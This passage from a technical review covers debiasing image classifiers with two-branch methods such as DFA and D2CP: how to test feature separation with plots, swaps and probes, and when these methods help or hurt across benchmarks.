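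The number of environments needed depends on the other assumptions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two auxiliary environments can identify causal models with invertible mechanisms if they vary sufficiently. In a synthetic example in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), several answers fitted two environments, but only one answer fitted all three.

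The environments also have to differ in how the spurious features depend on the label. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this dependence in a linear model. No amount of data identifies the invariant features if the dependence is the same in every environment, but they can almost always be identified if it varies in every spurious direction. Variation in all m spurious directions requires at least m + 1 environments, although fewer can be enough for identification if the bias has a simpler structure. Under further conditions, the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ.

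Zhou and colleagues add that the invariant direction can be identifiable from the data but impractical to compute. They construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of samples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. This is a worst case, and they expect simple biases like those in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds to be tractable.

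Even invariance across known environments is not always enough to identify the causes of the label. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that two of its assumptions are each necessary to identify them. Without one, a set of features can pass the invariance test while omitting some of the causes. Without the other, a set can pass while including effects of the label, such as colour in the first story.

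## How can one check that the two branches hold different information?

No theorem guarantees that two branches trained without bias labels will separate shape from colour, so researchers have to test the trained network. A classifier can be accurate on conflicting images while its intrinsic features still contain the colour, so high accuracy on those images is not enough. Researchers usually plot the features, reconstruct images from swapped features, measure accuracy after a swap, or train probes, which are small classifiers that try to read one attribute from one branch. Most of these tests need bias labels for the test images, even when training used none.

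### Two-dimensional plots

Lee and colleagues plotted the features from disentangled feature augmentation (DFA) with t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together on a plane. On Colored MNIST, the intrinsic features clustered by digit and the bias features by colour. These clusters are expected if the two branches hold different information, but they could also appear if the intrinsic features z_i still contained a little colour. That colour might be too weak to change which images are nearest neighbours, and so not show in the plot, but a classifier could still use it.

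The plot also doesn't show how far apart the clusters are, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves. For each image, t-SNE gives every other image at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. Suppose images are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 10.05 and 10.44 apart, so the clusters are barely distinct, but t-SNE can still produce the same plots.

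The absence of clusters in a plot is no more reliable as evidence than their presence. Bergam and colleagues made two clear clusters disappear from a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data. Müller and Berens avoided these distortions by limiting each branch to two numbers, which they could plot directly, but most networks need far more numbers per branch.

### Images from swapped features

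To see what the features contain, Lee and colleagues froze DFA's encoders and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from the joined vector. They then gave the decoder the intrinsic features of one image and the bias features of another. On Colored MNIST, the colour changed and the digit stayed the same. On BFFHQ, gender appeared to follow the bias features and age the intrinsic features. Lee and colleagues highlighted the faces with the clearest change in age.

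A convincing image does not rule out leakage. The decoder learned from original pairs, in which both halves come from the same image. If both halves contain colour, the decoder can take it from either one. If it takes colour from z_b, a swap will change the colour perfectly even though z_i also contains it. For the faces, Lee and colleagues also trained the decoder to make realistic images, so it may have filled in details that the features lacked.

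Swaps can also change too much. In a test by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the digit often changed along with the colour. They took the new bias features from an image that the bias classifier assigned to another class. That image usually showed a different digit, so any trace of the digit's shape in its bias features was transferred too. Someone who didn't know the bias would have to suspect both the digit and the colour.

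This result does not directly contradict the pictures from Lee and colleagues, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues ran the swap on their own model, Signal is Harder, not on DFA's encoders. It shows what a swap does when the features are imperfectly separated, but not how often DFA separates them imperfectly.

### Accuracy after a swap

Lee and colleagues also measured how a swap affects DFA's two classifiers. C_i should predict the class of the image that supplied z_i, and C_b should predict the bias attribute of the image that supplied z_b.

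| Dataset | Class from C_i, original | Class from C_i, swapped | Bias from C_b, original | Bias from C_b, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.08 | 71.40 | 98.07 | 94.29 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63 | 35.14 | 74.16 | 76.46 |
| BFFHQ | 57.40 | 58.40 | 49.00 | 51.60 |

They conclude from the small changes that the features are well separated. But a small change is weak evidence if colour is unrelated to the digit in the test images, as in their main results. Replacing one colour with another then doesn't change how often colour leads C_i to the wrong digit. If z_i held only shape and z_b only colour, C_i's average accuracy would stay the same however much it relied on colour.

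The fall of almost 5 points on Colored MNIST therefore suggests that z_i and z_b share some information. Perhaps z_b contains traces of the digit, which help C_i classify the original pairs but cause errors after a swap. Colour in z_i would be harder to detect this way, because it stays in z_i when the bias features are swapped.

Choosing the swaps deliberately makes a better test of whether C_i relies on z_b. One could take digits in their usual colour, give them the bias features of another colour, and count how often C_i's prediction changes to the digit that usually has the new colour.

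The BFFHQ scores are more worrying. A working bias branch should predict gender correctly almost every time, but 49.00 and 51.60 percent are about chance, since gender has two values in this dataset. If the test faces were all conflicting, as in the main BFFHQ results, every prediction matched either the person's gender or their age, but not both. For an old woman, "young" matches her gender and "old" matches her age. C_b would then have matched each about half the time, so its errors would be a poor way to identify conflicting faces.

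This is hard to reconcile with reconstructions in which gender seems to change. z_b may contain gender information that C_b makes little use of, since the decoder can use all 512 numbers in ways that a linear classifier cannot. The published faces may also be unusually good examples. Training a new classifier to predict gender from z_b would help show whether z_b contains that information.

### A protocol for probes

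Such a classifier is called a probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which computes

ŷ = g(Wz + b),

where z is the feature vector and g turns scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, while the encoder stays frozen. A full test of two branches needs four probes:

1. Collect images that the encoders have not trained on, with labels for both attributes and equal numbers of every combination.
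2. Compute z_i and z_b for each image and store them separately.
3. Train one probe for each pairing of branch and attribute on part of the images, and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this with shuffled labels and with untrained encoders, to get baselines.
5. Repeat it with a nonlinear probe, and with encoders from several training runs.

The images used for this check have to be balanced, so that each digit appears equally often in every colour. If 95 percent of them showed the digit in its usual colour, a probe could predict colour from shape alone with 95 percent accuracy. The shape branch would then seem to hold a lot of colour information even if the two branches were perfectly separated.

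The accuracies in the next table are invented to show three typical outcomes. Both attributes have two values, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Invented example | Class from z_i | Bias from z_i | Class from z_b | Bias from z_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split | 92 | 52 | 51 | 98 |
| Leaking intrinsic branch | 90 | 85 | 53 | 98 |
| Collapsed bias branch | 75 | 96 | 51 | 52 |

In the last row, the bias branch has learned neither attribute. Its errors therefore don't identify the conflicting images, so the sample weights are no longer higher for them. The intrinsic branch then trains much like an ordinary network and learns the bias.

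The baselines matter because even random features contain a lot of readable information, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. Colour, for example, easily survives an untrained network. If a probe predicts colour from z_i with 85 percent accuracy, this suggests that training made colour easier to predict if the figure for an untrained encoder is 55 percent, but harder if it is 99 percent.

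A probe can also memorise its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tested this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task, identifying parts of speech, and 71.2 percent on the random one. Another probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the features. Belinkov reports that nonlinear probes are generally more prone to this problem than linear ones.

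*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe scoring at chance shows only that the attribute is not linearly readable at that point in the network. But a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input. Comparing a linear and a nonlinear probe is therefore more informative than using either alone.

D2CP, a method by Zhao and colleagues, removes each classifier's directions from the other branch. Its own bias classifier therefore cannot extract any information from the projected class features, so testing them for bias information requires a new probe.

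### Present but unused

Müller and Berens used this kind of test on networks trained with bias labels. For chest X-rays, the class was fluid around the lungs and the bias was the patient's sex. Their probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the most common label among the 30 images with the most similar features. The last column repeats the AUC on X-rays with the correlation reversed.

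| Training | Class from z_i | Bias from z_i | Class from z_b | Bias from z_b | AUC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68 | 85 | 63 | 89 | 46 |
| Rebalancing only | 76 | 67 | 57 | 90 | 84 |
| Estimated mutual information | 80 | 52 | 50 | 90 | 85 |

Rebalancing and the mutual information penalty gave almost the same AUC, but only the penalty reduced both leaks to about chance. The contrast was sharper on digits, where line thickness was the bias. One combination of rebalancing with another penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, reached an AUC of 97 on reversed images, even though the probe could predict thickness from the intrinsic branch with 98 percent accuracy. The classifier evidently made little use of the thickness information in that branch.

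*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that debiasing can make the bias easier to read from a model's representations. Language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. On sentence pairs where that answer is wrong, a model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.9 percent and one trained with a debiasing method scored 74.0. Yet a linear probe for the word overlap scored 88.8 percent on the ordinary model and 93.0 on the debiased one, compared with 59.7 on a random encoder. The debiased model may need to recognise the overlap in order to discount it.

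*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe shows whether information is present but not whether the network depends on it. Testing dependence requires changing the information, for example with a deliberate swap, and checking whether the predictions change. Leakage still matters for a method such as DFA, because colour in z_i makes its swapped samples less useful.

### How accurate are D2CP's pseudo-labels?

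D2CP trains its bias branch on pseudo-labels, so another check is to compare these with the truth. Zhao and colleagues did so for gender on CelebA. They report recall, the share of each group whose pseudo-label was correct:

| Group | Training images | Recall, training | Recall, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 79.7 | 81.2 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
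| Blond men | 1,387 | 50.3 | 70.9 |

About 88 percent of the pseudo-labels in the training set were correct, but for blond men, the group that matters most, only about half were. About 700 blond men and 300 blond women had the pseudo-label "man", so roughly 70 percent of the blond people with that label were men, compared with under 6 percent of all blond people in the training set. Group DRO can therefore still give blond men extra weight, although it misses the half who were mislabeled.

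Zhao and colleagues also trained D2CP's two branches with random, mined and true bias labels, without the auxiliary groupings. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Random labels | Mined pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.34 | 83.28 | 90.44 |
| CelebA | 68.51 | 88.71 | 89.81 |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 0.0 | 88.41 | 92.75 |

Random labels did about as well as plain training on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the two-branch design evidently contributes little without information about the bias. The mined labels achieved about 95 percent of the possible gain on CelebA and Colored MNIST, but only about half of it on Waterbirds. These results don't show what the branches contain, because a network can reach good worst-group accuracy while its class features still encode gender.

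### Finding bias concepts from gradients

Probes require someone to name the bias and label it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, by Vitry and colleagues, describes a way to look for an unknown bias in a frozen classifier, using only class labels on a separate set of audit images. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Cut the images that the classifier assigns to the class into patches, and record the network's activations for each patch.
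2. Factorise the activations into a small number of concepts, so that each patch is approximately a sum of concepts with non-negative amounts.
3. For every false negative (a missed member of the class) and false positive (an image wrongly assigned to it), compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations a, and take one step that reduces the loss: a′ = a − d · ∇L, where d is the step size.
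4. Check which concepts the step switches on or off.

A concept's bias score is

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is the share of false negatives in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which the step switches the concept off. E_FP is the reverse for false positives. Suppose the step adds "sea" to 70 percent of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60 percent of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, with no changes in the other direction. The score is then 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with known biases.

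A missed waterbird still has the shape of a waterbird, so it probably lacks the usual background. This inference can fail if reeds hide the bird or the label is wrong.

The method shows the patches that most activate a flagged concept and lists words that an image-labelling model assigns to them. On Waterbirds, the words for one landbird concept included "bamboo", and those for a waterbird concept included "wave" and "sea". A person still has to decide that the sea is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird.

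On CelebA, the flagged concepts showed hair, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. They correlated only weakly with gender, at 0.16 on average compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. Gender is spread over the whole face, so small patches capture it poorly.

To test whether the classifier depends on the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues then removed them from the activations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9 to 63.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 43.4 to 53.8 percent on CelebA. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7 percent on Waterbirds and 45.4 percent on CelebA. On Colored MNIST, however, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2 percent to between 15.0 and 30.4 percent, depending on the audit images. This may be because colour and shape shared the same directions.

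The method can also raise false alarms. In networks trained on digits without a colour bias, it flagged one or two concepts on average, compared with about three to six in biased networks. It also needs enough errors to analyse, which are scarce when the audit images have the same skew as the training set.

One could apply this test to the intrinsic branch and its classifier in a two-branch method. If the highest-scoring concepts there are backgrounds, the separation has failed and the failure affects predictions.

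### Auditing with a few labelled images

An auditor who can label a few hundred images should concentrate on the rare combinations. Finding 50 blond men would take about 875 images if the auditor checked random blond people in CelebA's training set, but only about 70 if they checked those with D2CP's pseudo-label "man". However, the second sample contains only men that D2CP labelled correctly, who may be unusually easy cases. The auditor can use a smaller random sample to check whether the men D2CP mislabelled differ.

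With 50 images of each combination, the auditor could measure accuracy in every group, run deliberate swaps and train the four probes. The auditor would need to hold out half of the 200 images to test the probes, which gives a standard error of about 5 points near chance. That is enough to distinguish a probe accuracy of 85 percent from chance, but not 55 percent. A linear probe on 512 features can fit 100 training images perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on the other 100 counts.

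If the tests reveal a problem, the labels can help to fix it. Vitry and colleagues cite results for DFR, a method that retrains only a network's last layer on validation images with bias labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 63.8 and 53.8 percent from removing concepts. However, DFR used a larger network in the Waterbirds comparison. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, so DFR takes more labelling than a basic audit, and the auditor would need further labelled images to test the repaired classifier.

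## When does separating features help, and when does it make a classifier worse?

In its original paper, disentangled feature augmentation (DFA) beat plain training on every dataset. Other groups have since tested it on more kinds of training data and found that it often does worse than plain training when the bias is weak or affects only a few images. Its accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers choose which version of the network to keep.

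### Digits and objects at six conflict ratios

Vandenhirtz and colleagues ran plain training, Learning from Failure (LfF) and DFA on both standard datasets. They regenerated the dataset for each run, so their results also depend on which images happened to conflict with the bias. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images.

| Conflict ratio | Colored MNIST, plain | Colored MNIST, LfF | Colored MNIST, DFA | Corrupted CIFAR-10, plain | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, DFA |
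|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43.70 | 60.42 | 63.98 | 22.26 | 30.04 | 31.97 |
| 1% | 59.41 | 68.91 | 76.33 | 28.22 | 39.39 | 31.22 |
| 2% | 73.28 | 76.97 | 82.38 | 34.90 | 47.26 | 36.98 |
| 5% | 85.48 | 81.18 | 85.54 | 46.89 | 55.77 | 46.40 |
| 10% | 91.24 | 81.99 | 89.12 | 57.11 | 59.29 | 53.47 |
| 20% | 94.92 | 70.18 | 90.94 | 67.57 | 64.50 | 60.99 |

On the digits, DFA leads plain training by 20 points at the lowest ratio. The lead is gone at 5 percent, and at 20 percent DFA is 4 points behind. The trend is the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Vandenhirtz and colleagues write that plain training beats the debiasing methods on this dataset only at 20 percent, but in their results it also scores higher than DFA at 5 and 10 percent, though by less than DFA's variation between runs.

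On the digit images, LfF's accuracy fell from 81.99 to 70.18 percent when the share of conflicting images doubled from 10 to 20 percent, although the extra conflicting images should have made shape easier to learn. A likely reason is that the bias branch starts to learn shape too. It then misclassifies mainly the badly written digits, and LfF gives those the most weight.

Lee and colleagues originally found DFA slightly ahead of LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at every ratio, but here it trails LfF by 3.5 to 10 points at every ratio except the lowest. On Colored MNIST, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues found LfF ahead of DFA at 0.5 and 1 percent (74.01 to 71.04 at 1 percent) and behind it at 2 and 5 percent. Which method is better seems to depend on the implementation as much as on the data.

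### Conflicting results on BAR

On BAR, the set of action photographs, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues list DFA below plain training, at 52.31 versus 57.65 percent with a conflict ratio of 1 percent and 63.50 versus 68.60 percent with a ratio of 5 percent. The DFA and plain-training figures probably come from different experiments, so the gap may not show that DFA does harm. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues took the figures from a 2023 paper on another method, BiasAdv, and DFA's two scores are identical to those Lee and colleagues published in 2021. Lee and colleagues' own plain network scored only 35.32 and 49.91 percent, about 20 points below the plain baseline in the later comparison.

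Two other papers report that DFA beats plain training on BAR. *Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) reports 58.97 percent for DFA and 51.85 for plain training, although the plain score varied by almost 6 points between runs. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 59.11 for DFA and 35.32 for plain training, which is again exactly the 2021 baseline. Excluding results at a 5 percent conflict ratio, DFA ranges from 52 to 59 percent across these papers and plain training from 35 to 58. Whether DFA helps on BAR depends mainly on how well the plain network was trained.

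### Choosing which version of the network to keep

A network changes throughout training, so researchers have to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, to report. According to Seo and colleagues, the papers on DFA, BiasEnsemble and SelecMix (a method that blends pairs of training images) reported the checkpoint that did best on conflicting test images. Researchers can't select a checkpoint this way when the bias is unknown.

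Seo and colleagues therefore compared two rules for choosing a checkpoint. The first picks the one with the best accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training images, which have the same skew as the rest. The second picks the one with the best accuracy on conflicting test images. The table gives accuracy on conflicting images at a conflict ratio of 1 percent.

| Method | Colored MNIST, held-out images | Colored MNIST, conflicting test images | BFFHQ, held-out images | BFFHQ, conflicting test images |
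|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 37.84 | 40.56 | 54.54 | 58.76 |
| LfF | 50.44 | 71.04 | 54.64 | 65.72 |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 34.13 | 75.29 | 55.60 | 73.53 |
| DFA | 25.17 | 72.48 | 51.48 | 63.48 |
| DeNetDM | 44.94 | 46.54 | 59.53 | 64.13 |
| SelecMix | 73.54 | 78.85 | 62.76 | 73.56 |

The rule for choosing a checkpoint changes DFA's score on the digits by 47 points and that of plain training by less than 3. With the realistic rule, which uses a skewed validation set, DFA does worse than plain training on both datasets. With the other rule, it does much better on the digits and somewhat better on the faces. Using colour raises the score on a skewed validation set, so the realistic rule tends to pick a checkpoint from when the intrinsic branch still relied on colour.

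On digits, the problem largely disappears when the bias is weaker. At a conflict ratio of 5 percent, DFA scored 85.71 percent with the realistic rule and 87.25 percent with the other, while plain training scored about 77 percent. But on BFFHQ at the same ratio, plain training beat DFA under both rules, 76.88 percent to 73.36 and 80.84 to 78.64.

DeNetDM, which gives its two branches different depths, reached 84.44 percent accuracy on conflicting digits at a ratio of 1 percent in its own paper, but its best checkpoint reached only 46.54 percent in Seo and colleagues' experiments. Different settings may explain the gap. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned both branches on a validation set with bias labels. On the digits, they used a learning rate of 0.001, while Seo and colleagues used 0.01 for every method.

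Most of the main two-branch results relied on bias information at this stage, even though the training itself did not:

| Method | Basis for choosing settings or checkpoints | Uses bias information |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | accuracy on conflicting test images | yes |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | best test accuracy in each run | yes |
| DeNetDM | small unbiased validation set with bias labels | yes |
| D2CP | worst-group accuracy on validation images | yes |
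| Signal is Harder | loss on held-out training images | no |

### Weak and sparse biases

In the standard benchmarks, every value of the bias attribute indicates a class. For example, red indicates 0 and green indicates 1. Kuang and colleagues argue that real biases are seldom like this. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from the web, skateboards appear mostly with men. A skateboard is therefore a useful clue to a person's gender, but most photographs don't contain one, and its absence is almost no help in predicting gender.

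They describe such cases with two quantities. The magnitude of an attribute value a measures how far it shifts the class probabilities:

ρ_a = Σ_y P(y) · ln [P(y) / P(y | a)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall class distribution and the distribution among images with value a. The prevalence is the share of images that carry any value whose magnitude is above a threshold θ:

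Prv = Σ P(a), summed over the values with ρ_a > θ.

Suppose half the people in a photo collection are men, 5 percent of the photographs show a skateboard, and 90 percent of the people with skateboards are men. The magnitude of "skateboard" is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Among the other photographs, 47.9 percent of the people are men, so the magnitude of "no skateboard" is only about 0.001. With θ = 0.1, the prevalence is 0.05.

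At that threshold, Kuang and colleagues measured a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO. They measured 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of scores from a commercial algorithm that estimates whether convicted people will reoffend, where the bias concerns race. The usual benchmarks have a prevalence of 1. Two datasets cannot establish what is typical, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect low values. With two classes and a two-valued attribute, both values can be strong clues only if they are about as common as the classes they point to. For example, if an attribute appears in 5 percent of images and each class makes up half of them, the attribute's absence is only a weak clue to the class.

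When prevalence is low, some images are neither aligned nor conflicting, and Kuang and colleagues call these bias-neutral. A network can classify them only by the intrinsic attribute. When they are the majority, the bias branch learns the intrinsic attribute from them and its loss on them falls. LfF's formula then gives them little weight in the intrinsic branch, although they are the best training material available. Kuang and colleagues observed this when they tracked the weights during training.

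To measure the damage, they built versions of the two standard datasets with sparse biases, both strong and weak, and also trained on unbiased data. The table shows accuracy on balanced test images, including results for their proposed remedy.

| Bias in the training data | Colored MNIST, plain | Colored MNIST, DFA | Colored MNIST, DFA with remedy | Corrupted CIFAR-10, plain | Corrupted CIFAR-10, DFA | Corrupted CIFAR-10, DFA with remedy |
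|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread | 53.4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Strong but sparse | 89.8 | 72.2 | 89.0 | 65.1 | 54.5 | 61.6 |
| Weak and sparse | 91.7 | 74.9 | 91.4 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| None | 94.1 | 75.2 | 92.2 | 67.9 | 58.5 | 64.6 |

DFA helped only in the top row. It lost 19 points on unbiased digits, so applying it without knowing whether the data are biased is a serious risk. The size of the loss may depend on the implementation, since Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured a loss of only 4 points at a conflict ratio of 20 percent.

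The remedy, Debias in Destruction, changes only the bias branch's input. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of a digit but keeps its colour. The bias branch can no longer learn shape from the neutral images, so those images keep their weight in the intrinsic branch. For text, the method shuffles the words.

This remedy recovers most of what DFA loses, but DFA with the remedy is still slightly behind plain training in all six comparisons with a sparse bias or none. It did beat plain training on conflicting digits when the bias was strong but sparse, with 88.5 percent against 85.2 percent. The remedy makes DFA much safer on such data, but there is still little reason to choose DFA over plain training there.

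The gains were larger on some photo datasets. On Waterbirds, the remedy raised DFA from 56.75 to 68.04 percent, while plain training reached 56.53 percent. On NICO, which shows objects in different contexts, it raised DFA from 39.73 to 56.28 percent, while plain training reached 42.61 percent.

Kuang and colleagues also applied the remedy to Just Train Twice, the method that retrains on a first network's errors, and measured worst-group accuracy on three collections with naturally occurring biases:

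| Dataset | Plain training | Just Train Twice | With remedy | Group DRO (true bias labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 45.56 | 73.13 | 81.63 | 91.49 |
| CivilComments | 50.87 | 59.49 | 65.90 | 80.20 |
| MultiNLI | 76.41 | 73.02 | 75.73 | 78.67 |

On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, plain training was already close to Group DRO. There was little bias to remove, and both versions of Just Train Twice did slightly worse than plain training.

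Shuffling patches requires knowing that the class depends on shape and that the bias survives the shuffling. Kuang and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because people usually know which features they want a classifier to learn. But if colour defined the class and shape were the bias, as in the MCOLOR dataset of Lin and colleagues, shuffling would push the bias branch towards colour, the intrinsic attribute.

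### Several biases at once

Most two-branch methods have one bias branch and one set of sample weights. When a dataset has several biases, an image can conflict with one and agree with the rest, so the bias branch may still classify it correctly, which gives the image a low weight.

Biased MNIST is an extreme case. Each digit comes with seven attributes: its colour, size and position, the background's texture and texture colour, and an extra letter and that letter's colour. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, each attribute agrees with the digit with probability 0.95. If they do so independently, all seven agree in about 70 percent of the images. All seven conflict with a probability of less than one in a billion, so the training images almost certainly include none without at least one helpful clue.

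On test images, plain training scored 53.86 percent, DFA 44.52 and LfF 35.16. The lower scores may not mean that DFA and LfF do harm, because the plain network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the other two were. In a separate experiment, they trained the same kind of network on Biased MNIST from scratch, and it scored 33.73 percent. If DFA also started from scratch, it gained about 11 points over a comparable baseline.

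Li and colleagues' own method starts from the observation that different attributes are easiest to read at different depths. They froze a trained network with four blocks of layers and trained small classifiers on the output of each block. Background texture was easiest to read after the first block, and the digit's position and size after the last. Their method, Partition-and-Debias, therefore attaches an "expert" after each of the four blocks. Each expert receives intrinsic and bias features from two encoders and has a classifier for each kind, trained with the same losses and weights as LfF. Later in training it also recombines features from different images, much as DFA does. A small gating network then combines the experts' predictions:

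ŷ = Σ_i p_i · ŷ_i,

where ŷ_i is expert i's prediction and p_i is the weight that the gating network gives it.

The full method reached 70.43 percent on Biased MNIST. Most of this came from using several depths:

| Version | Biased MNIST | Chest X-rays from two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Two encoders and classifiers, no gating | 44.11 | 54.30 |
| Experts on the last block only | 52.06 | 58.83 |
| Experts at all depths, without sample weights, recombination or diversity loss | 67.49 | 58.47 |
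| Full method | 70.43 | 60.73 |

The diversity loss encourages the experts' bias classifiers to differ. Together, the three components missing from the third row added only 3 points on the digits and 2 on the X-rays. OccamNet, which has no bias branch and favours simple explanations for each image, scored 66.85 percent on the same digits. When there are many biases, using features from several depths may therefore matter more than separating intrinsic from bias features.

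Seo and colleagues tested two simultaneous biases on faces. The class was smiling, and most smiling people in the training set were young women.

| Method | Accuracy on images skewed like the training set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.62 | 46.90 |
| LfF | 62.15 | 51.08 |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 38.17 | 34.83 |
| DeNetDM | 96.17 | 47.58 |
| DFA | 79.56 | 53.75 |

DFA gained 7 points on the worst group but lost 17 on ordinary images. BiasEnsemble scored 38.17 percent, which is below chance for two classes, so the network had probably learned to predict the opposite of what gender and age suggest. DeNetDM changed almost nothing, which fits the paper's warning that differences in depth may be too coarse to handle several biases.

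### UrbanCars and the removal of named biases

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger failure on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. An ordinary linear classifier using frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classified 38.71 percent of the worst group correctly. After a method called PRISM had removed the biases from the features, the same kind of classifier got 3.23 percent right.

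This experiment tests PRISM, which uses a projection instead of training a separate bias branch or weighting samples. A language model lists likely biases from the class names alone and writes descriptions of scenes with and without them. PRISM then learns a projection that maps descriptions that differ only in the bias close together, and applies it to the image features. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, removes the directions that correspond to the bias words.

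The 3.23 percent also comes from a test in which the language model had to predict the biases. It could predict that city cars appear in cities, but it had little basis for predicting the second object, which is there only because the dataset's makers pasted it in. Mertia and colleagues repeated the test with descriptions that named both true biases. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in which both biases conflict with the class.

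| Method | Source of the bias names | Comparison with text prompts | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 0.00 | 38.71 |
| PRISM | language model | 1.61 | 3.23 |
| PRISM | experts | 30.65 | 17.74 |
| PRISM-mini | language model | 6.45 | 11.29 |
| PRISM-mini | experts | 9.68 | 20.97 |

When the biases are named correctly, PRISM's score with a trained classifier rises to 17.74 percent, still less than half the score without debiasing. But when CLIP classifies each image by comparing it with a text description of each class, removing the correctly named biases raises accuracy from 0 to 30.65 percent. Projection therefore does harm mainly when someone then trains a new classifier on the biased data.

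Mertia and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the directions for background and second object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Second, removing several directions may also destroy information about the car. The first explanation is less convincing when the experts have named both biases, because completely projecting out both directions would leave neither, however much they overlapped.

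The worst group seems to contain only 62 images, since every single-run score for it is a multiple of 1/62. If so, the classifier without debiasing got 24 of them right, PRISM got 2, and PRISM with the correct names got 11. These differences are unlikely to be noise, but gaps of a few points in this table mean little.

D2CP, the two-branch method that also uses projection, differs in that it takes its bias directions from a classifier trained on images and keeps adjusting the features during training, so the network can rebuild class information that the projection removes. These differences could matter, but it is unknown whether they would be enough on UrbanCars, which was not among the four datasets Zhao and colleagues used.

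### Training sets without conflicting images

Without conflicting images, nothing in the training data favours shape over colour. Seo and colleagues tested this case on four datasets, using held-out training images to choose checkpoints. The table shows accuracy on conflicting test images.

| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.56 | 37.96 | 20.03 | 21.74 |
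| LfF | 1.13 | 39.52 | 30.35 | 39.91 |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 0.66 | 34.20 | 40.12 | 63.11 |
| DFA | 0.81 | 35.12 | 23.81 | 37.95 |
| DeNetDM | 0.01 | 49.13 | 17.04 | 21.70 |
| BiasEdit | 91.28 | 62.46 | 59.04 | 58.28 |

On the digits, every two-branch method failed completely. DFA's swapping still produced artificial conflicting samples, but nothing pushed its intrinsic encoder to leave colour out of the features used in them.

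Separating features does less badly on photographs, perhaps because backgrounds and fur vary more than a fixed colour does, and some pictures show the bias only faintly. DFA gained 16 points on conflicting Waterbirds images and lost less than 5 on aligned ones. BiasEnsemble's accuracy on conflicting images was higher still, at 63.11 percent, but it reached only 48.37 percent on aligned ones. The average of the two is 55.74 percent, below the 58.42 percent of plain training.

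Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on conflicting test images makes this worse. Under that rule, SelecMix scored 83.71 percent on conflicting Waterbirds images and 27.94 percent on aligned ones. A classifier that ignored the background would do about equally well on both, so the SelecMix classifier had evidently learned to predict the bird that doesn't usually appear with the background.

BiasEdit can do better because it draws on pretrained models. Which of its two kinds of edit helps more depends on the dataset. On the digits, changing only the bias gave an average accuracy of 94.40 percent, while changing only the class gave 63.10 percent, possibly because general-purpose editors handle colour better than handwriting. On Waterbirds, changing the bird worked better than changing the background (72.02 against 66.87 percent).

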